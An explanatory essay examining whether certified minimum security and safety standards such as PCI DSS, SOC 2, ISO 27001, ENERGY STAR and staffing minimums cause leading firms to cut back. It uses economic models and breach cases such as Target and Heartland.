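# Compliance ceilings: do certified minimum standards displace better security and safety practice?

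## What is a compliance ceiling?

A compliance ceiling is a certified minimum that organisations stop at when they would have done more without the standard. Information security practitioners often warn that compliance ought to be a floor and that too many firms treat it as a ceiling. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Leaders Must View Compliance as the Floor, Not the Ceiling* and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Risk-Based vs. Compliance-Based Security* give this warning in nearly the same words. The worry also applies to the minimums that regulators and industry bodies set for hospitals, factories and consumer products, and to the safety practices of leading AI developers, which legislators have begun to write into law.

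A floor is the lowest level of practice that a standard allows. It is meant to lift weak organisations, and in principle it leaves strong ones free to go further. A floor becomes a ceiling when an organisation that was exceeding the minimum, or was on course to, does less because of the standard. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, comes closest to this definition in *Could Regulatory Compliance Encourage Weaker Security?*, where he wonders whether some organisations end up with "weaker security than they would have had otherwise". He offers reasons to suspect it, but no data.

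An example shows why the word "otherwise" matters. *Compliant, Yet Breached* (Chandola, 2017) mentions that payment-card rules require a firm to review its firewall rules every six months. Suppose a shop that had never reviewed its rules now does so twice a year. The standard has improved its practice. If an airline that used to review monthly cuts back to twice a year because the auditor checks for nothing more, the standard has become a ceiling. The same is true if a hotel chain with no reviews was planning monthly ones, but settled for two a year after reading the requirement. A simple before-and-after comparison would miss this ceiling because the hotel chain's security improved.

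The same standard can both raise practice at organizations that were below its level and hold back those that were already above it. Average practice may then rise while the best practice gets worse.

### Who writes, who checks and who relies

A standard is a published set of requirements. A control is a specific protective measure, and an attestation is a signed statement, by the organisation or an auditor, that controls are in place. Certification is a narrower term. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) defines it, using ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for this kind of checking, as a "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". Accreditation is confirmation by a further body that a certifier is competent. Audit scope means the systems, sites and period that an audit covers, and anything outside it is not examined.

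Different bodies hold these roles in different schemes. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards but does not issue certificates, which come from private certification bodies. A national accreditation body can assess a certification body against another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, but accreditation is optional, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated is at the top of this chain. It took over the work of the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) when the forum closed in January 2026.

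The card industry splits the work another way. The PCI Security Standards Council, an alliance of the major card brands, writes the rules and trains the assessors but does not enforce the rules. Each payment brand decides who must demonstrate compliance and how, according to the council's *What is the involvement of the PCI SSC* (2013). American accountants have a third arrangement, in which state law requires a licence and other accountants review a firm's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the AICPA, their professional body, told those reviewers in 2026 to look for firms that produce identical reports and tests for different clients.

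The audited organisation usually pays the auditor and wants to pass at a reasonable price. Others rely on the result, such as a bank deciding whether to keep a merchant's account open, a company choosing a payroll provider, or a government department awarding a contract. They would often prefer a stricter audit, but they seldom choose the auditor.

### Four schemes in common use

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a control standard, meaning that it lists specific measures, and it covers organisations that store, process or transmit card data. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) groups the measures under 12 headings and calls them a "minimum set of requirements" to which organisations may add. A firm can shrink its audit scope by isolating the systems that handle cards from the rest of its network, which the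 Council recommends partly because it makes the assessment cheaper. Large merchants receive a visit from a Qualified Security Assessor, who examines documents and settings, watches procedures, interviews staff and writes a report on compliance. Smaller ones generally answer a self-assessment questionnaire. Every quarter, an Approved Scanning Vendor also probes a merchant's internet-facing systems from outside. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) reports that only merchants with more than about a million card transactions a year face the on-site audit, so most online merchants depend on the questionnaire and the scan. Both the audit and the questionnaire end in a signed attestation of compliance. The Council issues no certificates, although people speak loosely of "PCI certified" firms, and its *Beware of PCI DSS compliance certificates* tells recipients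 to ask for the official forms instead.

SOC 2 is a report that customers read before trusting a service provider, such as a cloud host, with their data. A licensed accountant examines the provider's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The criteria fall into five categories (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), and a report may cover any or all of them. A Type I report gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed. A Type II report also covers whether they operated effectively throughout a stated period, and lists the auditor's tests and their results. The provider partly sets the standard it is judged against. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), managers describe their system and assert that its controls give reasonable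 assurance of meeting the commitments they have made to customers, and the auditor gives an opinion on that assertion. Managers may also leave a subcontractor's controls out of the description. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki insists that SOC 2 is not a certification, because two providers with SOC 2 reports may have undergone quite different examinations.

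ISO 27001 is a management-system standard, which means it certifies a process for managing risk, not a level of performance. The organisation chooses a scope, assesses the risks inside it and selects controls to bring each risk down to what DEWR, Australia's employment department, calls "an acceptably low level". It records these choices in a statement of applicability. An annex lists candidate controls (93 in the 2022 edition, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*), and the organisation may leave out any of them if it gives a reason. *How to write an ISO 27001 Statement of Applicability*, by the consultancy High Table, remarks that a firm can hold the certificate with very few of these controls. Scope also varies, so the scope statement matters as much as the certificate. The software company Visma Verzuim's *Statement of Applicability ISO 27001:2022* (2023)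 covers customer information across development, hosting, maintenance, consultancy, sales and support, as well as corporate information, while another company might certify a single product. Because ISO 27001 sets no common level of security, a ceiling under it would differ from one under PCI DSS, in that a firm would stop at the amount of risk management that satisfies its certifier.

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme, launched in 2014, with five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access control and malware protection. Chris Ensor of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes its origin in the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials*. Government analysts had investigated attacks on several large organisations and judged that at least one of five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. Outside experts proposed many more controls,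 but the designers kept to five. They weighed each addition against a single threat, an attacker on the internet using publicly known tools, and knew that every extra control would make the scheme harder and more expensive for applicants. At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body checks the answers. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent assessor tests the systems. A company called IASME runs the scheme through about 380 certification bodies, which issued 37,298 basic and 11,950 Plus certificates in the year to March 2025.

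### Four failures behind one slogan

People use the slogan "compliance is not security" to make at least four different complaints. The Infosecurity Magazine article makes several of them in a few lines: checklists omit important threats, an audit is a snapshot, attackers exploit the gaps between audits, and leaders tick the box and move on. The same article credits FedRAMP, the American government's security programme for cloud services, with raising security across the commercial market, which is the opposite of a ceiling. Practitioners' opinions don't show which complaint is meant either. In *Above and Beyond*, only 10 of 40 participants from essential-service organisations believed that compliance programmes were sufficient by themselves to establish baseline security. The paper notes that the standards might be at fault, or that organisations might not be following them properly.

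The complaints are worth separating because they call for different remedies. If the standard is weak, its writers can tighten it. If auditors miss violations, someone can supervise them, and if practice slips after the audit, more frequent checks will help. None of these remedies is sure to remove a compliance ceiling. Heavier auditing could even make one worse by giving firms another reason to move money towards whatever auditors check.

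A **weak standard** leaves an organisation exposed even when it meets every requirement, because the requirements are too low or leave something out. To show this, a researcher has to assume full compliance and look for the security problems that remain. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for such problems in *Compliance Cautions*, after observing that nobody had systematically evaluated any compliance standard this way. A standard has to be judged against its purpose. Cyber Essentials addresses attacks that use publicly known tools, so a foreign intelligence service breaching a certified company does not reveal a defect in the scheme.

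In a **missed violation**, the requirement exists, the organisation breaks it, and the auditor passes the organisation anyway. An independent test of the same systems at the time of the audit provides good evidence of this. Rahaman and colleagues got stronger evidence by planting the violations themselves. They built a shopping website, BuggyCart, with 35 security flaws that they could switch on and off, 29 of which an outside scan should be able to detect. They then bought scans from six commercial services at prices from $250 to $2,995 a year. All six certified versions of the site that still had major vulnerabilities, such as sending sensitive information without encryption. Since the researchers knew which flaws were present during each scan, neither a weak standard nor later neglect can explain the result. The finding applies only to external scans, as the team did not study on-site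 audits.

**A lapse** occurs when an organisation complies on the day of the audit and slips afterwards. Showing this requires repeated measurements between audits, or logs that record when a control stopped working. The PCI Security Standards Council expects lapses, since it advises firms to build the controls into daily business and to review them between assessments. A single measurement is of little use. For example, Rahaman and colleagues scanned 1,203 working shopping sites and found that 86% had violations that should have disqualified them. Some of those sites may have passed a careless scan, and others may have passed a sound one and changed their settings later, but the 86% figure doesn't show how many sites were in each group.

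A **compliance ceiling** exists when a standard causes an organisation to do less than it would have done without it. There is a loss even if the standard is reasonable, the auditor is competent and the controls are in constant use, because the organisation would otherwise have had something better. Of the four complaints, only this one is about what would have happened without the standard, and it is by far the hardest to prove.

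Identifying a compliance ceiling requires a comparison. The most direct method is to track organisations from before a standard applies to them until well after, alongside similar organisations it never covers, and to report results for leaders and laggards separately. If the leaders cut back, or improved more slowly than their counterparts outside the standard, a ceiling is a serious explanation. Internal records can also point to displacement, which is the loss of better practice when effort, money or attention moves to what the standard checks. For example, they might show a cancelled project, or a budget that moved from an unlisted measure to a listed one.

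Researchers can also look for bunching, an unusual concentration of firms or products at or just above a threshold. Bunching suggests that firms aim for the threshold, but it can occur either because weaker firms improved to meet it or because stronger firms cut back to it. To distinguish a ceiling, researchers need to check whether fewer firms are well above the threshold than there would be without the standard.

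A breach at a certified firm provides none of these comparisons. Target had a clean PCI DSS assessment when thieves took 40 million customers' card details in 2013, and Chandola lists it with Staples, FedEx and others as compliant yet breached. Each case could reflect a weak standard, a missed violation, a lapse or bad luck, since no standard guarantees protection against every attacker. The list also leaves out certified firms that were not breached and uncertified firms that were, so it cannot be used to compare breach rates. Above all, a breach does not show whether the firm would have had better defences without the standard, which is the question a compliance ceiling raises.

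Even when a firm visibly does the minimum, it can be unclear whether the standard displaced better practice. Chandola describes a company that protected its payment terminals with locks and cameras, as PCI DSS required. The locks were easy to open and the cameras recorded nothing in the dark, so intruders tampered with the terminals and stole data. The finance department had earlier refused a request for better equipment because of the cost. This looks like a ceiling, since staff wanted more and the company stopped at the letter of the rule. But an assessor who accepted those cameras had arguably missed a violation, and without PCI DSS the finance department might not have paid for any locks at all.

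## Why would a minimum standard hold back the best firms?

A firm that already exceeds a standard can keep its current practices and still get certified, so it is not obvious why it would cut back. A small model shows what has to change before it would.

### A firm facing a threshold

Suppose a firm chooses a level of quality, q, such as the strength of its security or the efficiency of its refrigerators. Each unit of quality earns the firm v, through higher prices, loyal customers or avoided losses. Reaching quality q costs q²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. The firm's payoff is v·q − q²/2, which is highest when q equals v, because beyond that point another unit costs more than it earns. Now suppose a certification scheme adds a bonus of 3 for any firm with quality of at least 5, perhaps because large customers buy only from certified suppliers. The payoffs below include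 the bonus.

| Firm | q = 3 | q = 4 | q = 5 | q = 6 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard, v = 3 | 4.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Leader, v = 6 | 13.5 | 16 | 20.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Leader after v falls to 4 | 7.5 | 8 | 10.5 | 9 | 5 |

Without the scheme, the laggard would stop at 3 and earn 4.5. With it, the laggard moves up to 5 because it earns 5.5 there. The leader was already at 6, where the scheme raises its earnings from 18 to 21. It stays there because dropping to 5 would earn it 20.5. A bigger bonus would not change this, because the leader receives the bonus at either level.

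A threshold alone therefore doesn't create a ceiling, although it does create bunching. Any firm with v between about 2.55 and 5 ends up at exactly 5, and all of them have come up from below. (Below 2.55, the bonus isn't worth the cost of reaching the line.)

The leader lowers its quality only if its reward for quality, v, falls. If buyers stop looking beyond the badge and v drops to 4, the leader's best choice is exactly 5, the threshold. Without the bonus, it would choose 4. If v dropped only to 5.5, the leader would choose 5.5, and a researcher who looked only for firms clustered at the threshold would miss that loss.

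The result is also a compliance ceiling only if v fell because the standard itself lowered the reward for quality above the line. In a recession, customers might pay less for quality even without a certificate. The leader would then have dropped to 4 if there were no certificate, and the certificate would be keeping it at 5.

### What could lower the reward

The most obvious possible explanation is that buyers check only for the certificate, because judging a supplier's security themselves takes time and expertise. If customers who used to study the details now rely on the certificate, a leading firm earns less from exceeding the standard. But many customers never studied the details and paid nothing extra for high quality before the certificate existed, so the firm loses nothing when they start to rely on it. The size of the effect therefore depends on how many customers stop studying the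 details because of the certificate. The law could have a similar effect, since a rule that shields compliant firms from liability reduces the losses a firm avoids by doing more than the standard requires.

Complying with a standard can also hold back a leading firm by drawing staff and money away from its better practices. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the general theory in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). When an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them, paying for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. Their best-known example is a teacher who is paid according to test scores and so neglects whatever the tests leave out.

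A security team that divides its effort between checked work, c, and unchecked work, u, faces the same problem. Suppose it earns 6 for each unit of either, and its costs are c²/2 + u²/2 + c·u/2. The last term makes each task harder as effort on the other rises, because the same people do both. The team does best with 4 units of each. If a standard then raises the reward for checked work to 7, checked work rises to 5.33 and unchecked work falls to 3.33, even though the reward for unchecked work is still 6. Total effort rises, so a manager who counted hours would see an improvement.

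This displacement depends entirely on the last term. Without it, unchecked work would stay the same. If the two tasks helped each other, unchecked work would rise. For example, an auditor might demand a list of every server that also helps staff hunt for intruders. Finding out whether a particular standard displaces better work therefore requires looking at how tasks share people and tools. A long checklist isn't enough to show that it does.

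Many American states require nursing homes to provide a minimum number of nursing hours per resident. Chen and Grabowski (2014) found that these minimums raised total nursing hours per resident by 5% on average. The rules counted all direct-care staff equally and no other staff, and homes responded by using more aides relative to professional nurses and cutting staff who did not provide direct care. Residents still seem to have benefited overall, since inspectors cited fewer severe deficiencies and some health conditions that need intensive nursing improved. The minimums were arguably worth having even though they displaced some valuable work.

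Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who can't measure everything may do best to pay a flat wage. That works only if people do some of the unmeasured work for their own reasons, and those reasons may be fragile. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One reading is that parents had felt obliged to be on time and came to see lateness as something they could buy. Engineers who secure systems out of professional pride might similarly come to think that meeting the auditor's list is enough. The comparison is loose, because certification doesn't let firms pay to fall short. But if it holds, abolishing the standard would not restore the lost motivation.

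### How leaders respond to better rivals

The model above has only one firm. In a real market, a standard also improves a leader's competitors, and economists have long argued about how the leader responds. Most of their models concern compulsory minimums, which every seller must meet.

Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) starts from a competitive market in which buyers can't tell good sellers from bad ones. Good sellers get the same price as bad ones, so some of the best leave. A minimum standard removes the worst sellers, which raises average quality and makes buyers willing to pay more. Hotz and Xiao (2005), in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care*, call this the quality-assurance effect. A minimum also raises costs and takes away cheap options that some buyers preferred, which they call the cost-of-quality effect. Which effect is larger depends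 partly on how sensitive buyers are to price. When the quality-assurance effect is larger, a minimum gives the best sellers a reason to stay.

In the model in Uri Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991), a minimum standard leads the higher-quality firm to improve further, which is the opposite of a ceiling. Two firms first choose quality, which they pay for through a fixed cost such as research, and then compete on price. Buyers can see quality and differ in how much they will pay for it. *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition* (Pezzino, 2006) explains that the minimum forces the lower-quality firm to improve, which makes the two products more alike and price competition stronger. The higher-quality firm then raises its own quality to restore some of the difference. Consumers gain and the lower-quality firm's profit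 rises, but the higher-quality firm's profit falls because it spends more on quality.

Several later models keep this result while changing Ronnen's assumptions. In Claude Crampes and Abraham Hollander's *Duopoly and Quality Standards* (1995), higher quality raises the cost of each unit instead of a fixed cost, and a mild standard still leads both firms to raise quality. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, also find that both firms raise quality, but that a leader that can commit to its quality before the regulator acts can induce the regulator to choose a weaker standard.

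Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, finds that a mild standard slightly raises the leader's quality, though the paper is sometimes read as a counterexample. He assumes that firms choose how much to produce and let the market set the price, which makes competition gentler than in Ronnen's model. The standard then lowers total welfare, because both firms lose profit and their combined loss exceeds consumers' gain. Lambertini and Tampieri (2011), in *Minimum Quality Standard Under Cournot Competition and Pollution*, give an example with the same kind of competition, in which a standard raises the weaker firm's quality by 10% and the leader's by about 0.15%.

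Economists have had to change another assumption to get a model in which the leader cuts quality. Carlo Scarpa (1998) kept Ronnen's price competition and added a third firm. When a minimum standard raises the weakest firm's quality, the middle firm improves too, to get away from it. The leader then cuts quality to save money rather than moving further ahead, because its rival is now closer and price competition has become so fierce that top quality no longer pays for itself. Pezzino kept the three firms but had them compete on quantity, and the leader's quality rose again, though only by about 0.012 units for each unit added at the bottom.

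In *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards*, Garella (2003) finds that a minimum standard can lead the better firm to cut quality even when there are only two firms, if buyers also care about brand or design. In Ronnen's model, only the gap in quality protects the firms from a price war, so the leader has a strong reason to restore the gap when a standard narrows it. In Garella's model, brand loyalty already gives the leader some protection. The stronger effect is that the improved rival takes some of the leader's customers, and the leader earns less from extra quality when fewer people buy it. Suppose the weight buyers give to brand is 1 in Garella's equations and quality costs the weaker firm twice as much as the leader. Without a standard, the leader chooses a quality of 0.356 and the weaker firm 0.156. With a minimum of 0.25, the weaker firm rises to 0.25 and the leader falls to 0.344.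 Average quality can rise or fall, depending on how many people buy from each firm.

Garella also finds that a minimum can affect quality even if no firm was going to fall below it. If buyers are unsure how good a newcomer is, the minimum rules out the lowest quality they feared. This makes the newcomer a stronger competitor, so the established leader lowers its quality. But when buyers are equally unsure about two similar firms, such a minimum can raise the quality of both.

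The theory doesn't settle whether leaders will raise or lower their quality. Security vendors plausibly fit Garella's assumptions at least as well as Ronnen's, since customers often stay with a product for reasons other than its security. But the leader stays above the minimum even in Garella's model, and buyers in both models reward quality above the minimum when they can see it. For a leader to drop to the minimum, as in the last row of the table, many buyers probably have to respond to the badge alone.

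### Refrigerators at the line

ENERGY STAR, a voluntary American label for energy-efficient products, is a good place to look for such buyers because efficiency is easy to measure. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the scheme in 1992. A refrigerator earns the label by using a set percentage less electricity than the legal maximum for its type. The required reduction was 10% until 2004, then 15%, and 20% from April 2008. For most of the scheme's history, manufacturers only had to send the EPA a list of qualifying models, so the label cost them almost nothing beyond the engineering needed to qualify.

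Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, plotted the efficiency of full-size refrigerators on the US market from 2003 to 2010. Most models clustered at either the legal minimum or the ENERGY STAR requirement. The ENERGY STAR cluster grew over time as the other shrank. When the EPA raised the requirement, manufacturers introduced models within the year that met the new level, and dropped those that had lost the label. Few models far exceeded the requirement unless the EPA had announced a new one. Schemes with several levels can produce the same clustering at each level.

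The growth of the higher clump counts in the label's favor, since it suggests that some products came up from below. The shortage of models above the line is harder to interpret. Houde argues that a simple pass-or-fail label crowds out very efficient products when enough buyers rely on it. He also mentions that manufacturers may instead hold back innovations so that the regulator won't tighten the requirement. A leading firm would stop at the line in both cases, but only the first explanation involves buyers who look only at the label.

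There is separate evidence that such buyers exist. American refrigerators also carry a compulsory label, EnergyGuide, which estimates running costs. Houde divides shoppers into those who use EnergyGuide and ignore ENERGY STAR, those who look only for the ENERGY STAR badge, and a large group who pay no attention to energy at all. Shoppers in the second group will pay far more for the badge than they can expect to save on electricity, and manufacturers and retailers charge 1% to 6% more for certified models. In the threshold model, these shoppers provide the bonus for meeting the standard but pay nothing extra for quality above it.

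Some buyers who rely on the badge might have shopped carefully without it. Houde (2018), in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, found that the label may help some people pay attention to energy use but may discourage others from reading the more accurate information. The best firms lose buyers in the second group.

Houde (2018), in *The Incidence of Coarse Certification*, used an economic model fitted to detailed data to simulate the refrigerator market without the ENERGY STAR label. In the simulation, removing the label led more refrigerators to only just meet the legal minimum, but a small share far exceeded the label's requirement, by enough to raise the market's overall efficiency. Consumers in every income group were better off without the label, and well-off households in places with expensive electricity gained the most. Firms did slightly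 better with the label.

This simulation result is about as close as the economics literature comes to a measured compliance ceiling. The label has covered refrigerators nationwide for decades, so nobody has observed the current market without it. The result also depends on the details of the model. In simulations from an earlier draft, *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde 2013), ENERGY STAR performed surprisingly well, and without the label most refrigerators just met the legal minimum. Even in the later work, Houde found that the label could improve welfare if energy was cheap or the requirement was very strict.

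The later result also depends on shoppers who would respond to information about running costs if the badge disappeared. They can do so because the EnergyGuide label on the refrigerator shows the figure. Companies choosing a payroll provider have no equivalent figure for its security. If few of them could judge security without a certificate, the certificate would distract few careful buyers, and the crowding-out that Houde describes would be weaker.

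### Child care centres and nursing homes

There is more direct evidence on compulsory minimums, because American states set their own and change them at different times. Researchers have studied child care in particular, where states regulate things like the number of children per staff member and staff education, and some centres do far better than the law requires.

Chipty and Witte (1997), in *An Empirical Investigation of Firms' Responses to Minimum Standards Regulations*, looked at both the average and the best quality available in each market. Where standards did not drive firms out, they could raise both. Chipty and Witte suggest that good centres improved to stay distinct from their newly improved rivals, as in Ronnen's model. Both the average and the maximum could fall when excessively high standards drove out high-quality firms.

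A minimum standard might drive out the best firms, possibly because leading firms lose profit when their rivals improve, even if the leaders already comply. *The Impact of Minimum Quality Standards on Firm Entry* (Hotz and Xiao, 2005) reports that this exit can happen in Crampes and Hollander's model, where high-quality firms are the first to leave when quality raises the cost of each unit and there is no upfront investment to recover. The market then loses good practice because of the standard, but it doesn't have a compliance ceiling, since the leaders have closed instead of settling at the minimum.

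Chipty and Witte had data on roughly 1,000 centres from 1990 only. States with strict rules may differ from other states in many ways, including how much parents care about quality. Hotz and Xiao dealt with this problem by following centres across the country through the censuses of 1987, 1992 and 1997, which let them compare states that changed their rules with states that didn't. They measured high quality by accreditation from the National Association for the Education of Young Children, whose requirements are well above any state's legal minimum. The share of centres with this accreditation rose from 0.8% in 1987 to 9.4% in 1997.

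Requiring one fewer infant per staff member cut the number of centres in an average local market by about 9% to 11%, with the losses concentrated in poorer areas. The share of centres with accreditation rose, but part of that rise could be due to unaccredited centres closing. If ten of a hundred centres are accredited and ten others close, the share rises from 10% to 11.1% without any centre improving. However, Hotz and Xiao also examined accreditation at individual centres and mostly found effects in the same direction. They consider their results consistent with Ronnen's prediction that leading firms improve, although they could not test the mechanism.

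The gains went mainly to richer areas, and in very poor areas the estimated effect on accreditation was negative. The effect also depended on the type of rule. In the earlier version of their study, Hotz and Xiao found that stricter requirements for staff education discouraged accreditation. That finding fits the multitask model, in which money a centre spends on better-educated staff is not available for the other things accreditors look at. But a centre could equally have given up on accreditation because the new rule reduced its profits.

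The clearest sign that the best firms cut back after a minimum is introduced comes from nursing homes. The economists Bowblis and Ghattas (2017) studied New Mexico and Vermont after both states introduced new staffing minimums. They compared homes that had been below the new level, and homes that had been well above it, with homes that had no need to change. Low-staffed homes hired more people, often in cheaper grades, while high-staffed homes cut their staffing and used fewer contract workers, so the gap between the best-staffed and worst-staffed homes narrowed.

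Another study of nursing homes, *Do Minimum Quality Standards Improve Quality?*, which covers 1996 to 2005, estimates that requiring an extra half-hour of licensed nursing per resident per day raised the quality of care by 25%, mainly because low-quality homes improved. A March 2026 study by Rachel Werner and colleagues found that state staffing mandates between 2010 and 2023 raised staffing and had a minimal effect on closures, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

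The cuts at high-staffed homes have at least three possible explanations. Managers may have taken the new minimum as a sign of how much staffing was enough, which would be the clearest case of a compliance ceiling. Low-staffed homes may have hired from the same pool of nurses, making them scarcer and more expensive. In the threshold model, a 20% rise in the cost of quality lowers the leader's quality from 6 to 5, even though its customers value quality as much as before. Or some of the homes may have had unusually high staffing beforehand and drifted back towards normal, which would make the effect of the rule look larger than it was. Bowblis and Ghattas found little change in measures of quality other than staffing, so the best-staffed homes may also have cut nurses whose absence residents hardly noticed.

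## What do breaches at certified retailers show?

The nursing-home studies compared similar organisations before and after a rule changed. Arguments about payment security usually rest on weaker evidence, namely cases of firms that passed a PCI DSS audit and then lost millions of card numbers. Target is the best-known example, and enough is public about its breach to examine which of the four failures it involved.

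### Target in 2013

In September 2013, the security company Trustwave certified that Target complied with PCI DSS. Around the same time, thieves emailed malware to Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania, and apparently stole the login it used for Target's billing and project systems. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which staff compiled from press reports and expert analyses, reconstructs what happened next.

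The thieves entered Target's network on 12 November. They tested their malware on a few tills, and by 30 November they had infected most of Target's tills. The malware copied card details from each till's memory while they were unencrypted. On 30 November the thieves also installed a program to send the data out of the network, and FireEye, Target's malware detection system, raised an urgent alert. Target's antivirus software had flagged the same server about two days earlier. More alerts followed on 2 and 3 December, when the thieves updated their program. Target's security team did not act on the alerts, and had not allowed FireEye to delete malware automatically.

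The thieves copied data out of Target's network for about two weeks from 2 December. Target learned of the theft from the Department of Justice on 12 December and removed most of the malware three days later. It announced the theft of data from 40 million card accounts on 19 December. In January it added that the thieves had taken names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses for up to 70 million customers.

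It is harder to say which of these events broke PCI DSS. The standard required two-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone, for remote access to a payment network. Target rarely required it of small contractors, but Fazio's billing portal was not part of the payment system. Gartner analyst Avivah Litan told KrebsOnSecurity (2014), journalist Brian Krebs's site, that Target would not have needed two-factor logins for everyone if it believed it had isolated its payment network properly.

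Target hired investigators from Verizon days after discovering the theft. They found that nothing inside the network stopped an intruder from reaching every till in every store, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). PCI DSS lets a firm leave systems out of the audit only if it has separated them from card data. If the barriers were already missing in September, the audit scope was too narrow and Trustwave missed a violation. If they failed later, Target's compliance lapsed after the audit. A missed violation is more plausible, because a retailer with nearly 1,800 stores seems unlikely to have lost all its internal barriers within ten weeks.

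The thieves may also have used a default account that came with management software. PCI DSS required firms to change or remove such accounts, but the Senate staff could not confirm that the thieves had used one. The evidence is clearer that the detection system worked and people failed to respond to its alarms. An audit in September could not have observed this lapse in practice, because it happened weeks after the auditor had left.

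### Heartland, Hannaford and a busy auditor

Heartland Payment Systems, a company that passes card payments from shops to the card networks, lost nearly 130 million records in 2008. *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010) summarises a Federal Reserve workshop at which the company's chief executive, Bob Carr, described the breach. A web form written eight years earlier was open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the system runs them. Attackers used the flaw in late 2007. They then spent almost six months getting from the corporate network into the separate payment network, where they installed software that copied card data as it moved.

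Trustwave certified Heartland on 30 April 2008, when the attackers were already inside the corporate network. Auditors had passed Heartland several times while the flaw existed, so a lapse after the audit cannot explain the breach. Either the auditors missed a violation or the audit's scope excluded the place where the attack began. Carr later said the auditors had also overlooked an entire data centre, although he doubted that a proper assessment would have prevented the breach.

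Heartland's case also suggests that the standard was weak. PCI DSS required firms to encrypt card data on public networks such as the internet, but not on their own internal networks. SC Magazine's *Is PCI working?* reported at the time that many experts suspected the attackers had exploited this gap. Hannaford, a supermarket chain that announced a breach in early 2008, had also lost data in transit after passing its audit. Carr complained that the industry should have learned about the technique from Hannaford within weeks, yet thieves used it many more times before they reached Heartland's data.

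The Star Tribune's *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014) found that Trustwave had given clean reviews to at least six other companies that later suffered breaches. RBS WorldPay, a payment processor, passed its review in July 2008. About three months later, criminals used data from its systems to take more than $9.4 million from cash machines in 12 hours. A former Trustwave assessor told the newspaper that he completed about one assessment a week and often saw errors in the company's audits. He said someone on a $100,000 salary could earn another $30,000 to $50,000 by producing as many reports as possible. Trustwave declined to comment.

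The assessor's account gives a believable reason for missed violations, but the list of breached clients is weaker evidence. Trustwave was the largest auditing firm and had carried out thousands of audits, most with no known problem afterwards. Visa and MasterCard kept the list of merchants and their auditors secret, so outsiders could not tell whether Trustwave's clients were breached more often than other auditors' clients.

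### Why most breached firms could be certified

The same difficulty affects any list of certified firms that suffered breaches. Suppose 1,000 firms handle cards and 800 of them are certified. In one year, 16 of the certified firms (2%) and 10 of the others (5%) suffer a breach. Most of the 26 breached firms are certified, even though certified firms were 60% less likely to suffer a breach.

Judging the certificate requires comparing the percentage of victims that are certified with the percentage of all firms that are certified. Here, 62% of victims are certified, compared with 80% of all firms. If certified and uncertified firms faced the same risk, about 21 of the 26 victims would be certified. The figures imply that certified firms' breach rate is about 60% lower, but the standard might not be the cause, because well-run firms may find it easier both to pass audits and to keep thieves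 out.

An average can also hide a compliance ceiling. Suppose that without the standard, 100 of the 800 certified firms would have a 1% risk of a breach each year and the other 700 would have a 5% risk. The expected total would be 36 breaches a year. With the standard, all 800 have a 2% risk, and the expected total is 16. The standard prevents 20 breaches a year, but it doubles the risk at the 100 firms that would have been safest without it.

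### Was any breached firm compliant?

Card companies reply that a certified firm can still be out of compliance when it is breached. At a summit in March 2009, weeks after Heartland announced its breach, Visa executive Ellen Richey said that no breached firm had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach (Visa, 2009), which would mean that Heartland was certified but not compliant. She called the annual audit a minimum requirement and said that true compliance took continuous effort.

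The distinction is fair, and Verizon's data support it. Verizon audits firms that handle payment cards, and it checks some of them several months before their annual audit. Nearly all of the firms in Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) had passed an earlier audit, but only 14.3% had every required control in place at the interim check in 2023, down from 43.4% in 2020. The published percentages fit a sample of about 63 firms, nine of them fully compliant, so the 14.3% figure is imprecise. Verizon also thinks that preparing for a new version of the standard distracted firms that year. But compliance was also low in earlier years. Digital Transactions, a trade publication, reported that 80% of firms failed the interim check in Verizon's 2015 report and 92.5% in its 2013 report.

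Most of these firms were close to full compliance. On average, 4.5% of controls were not in place in 2023, compared with 4.0% in 2020. Full compliance fell by two-thirds while the average gap barely changed, because one missing control is enough to fail a firm. Stevens and colleagues counted 851 controls in the 2016 version of PCI DSS. If each control were in place 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, a firm would have all 851 in place only about 43% of the time.

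Visa's claim is therefore weak evidence on whether compliance prevents breaches. If thieves had picked firms at random in 2023, about six in seven of their victims would have been out of compliance. A long run of breaches with no compliant victims would be better evidence, provided investigators searched unbreached firms just as hard. But an annual auditor checks only a sample of systems, while an investigator called in after a breach knows that something went wrong and looks for the cause.

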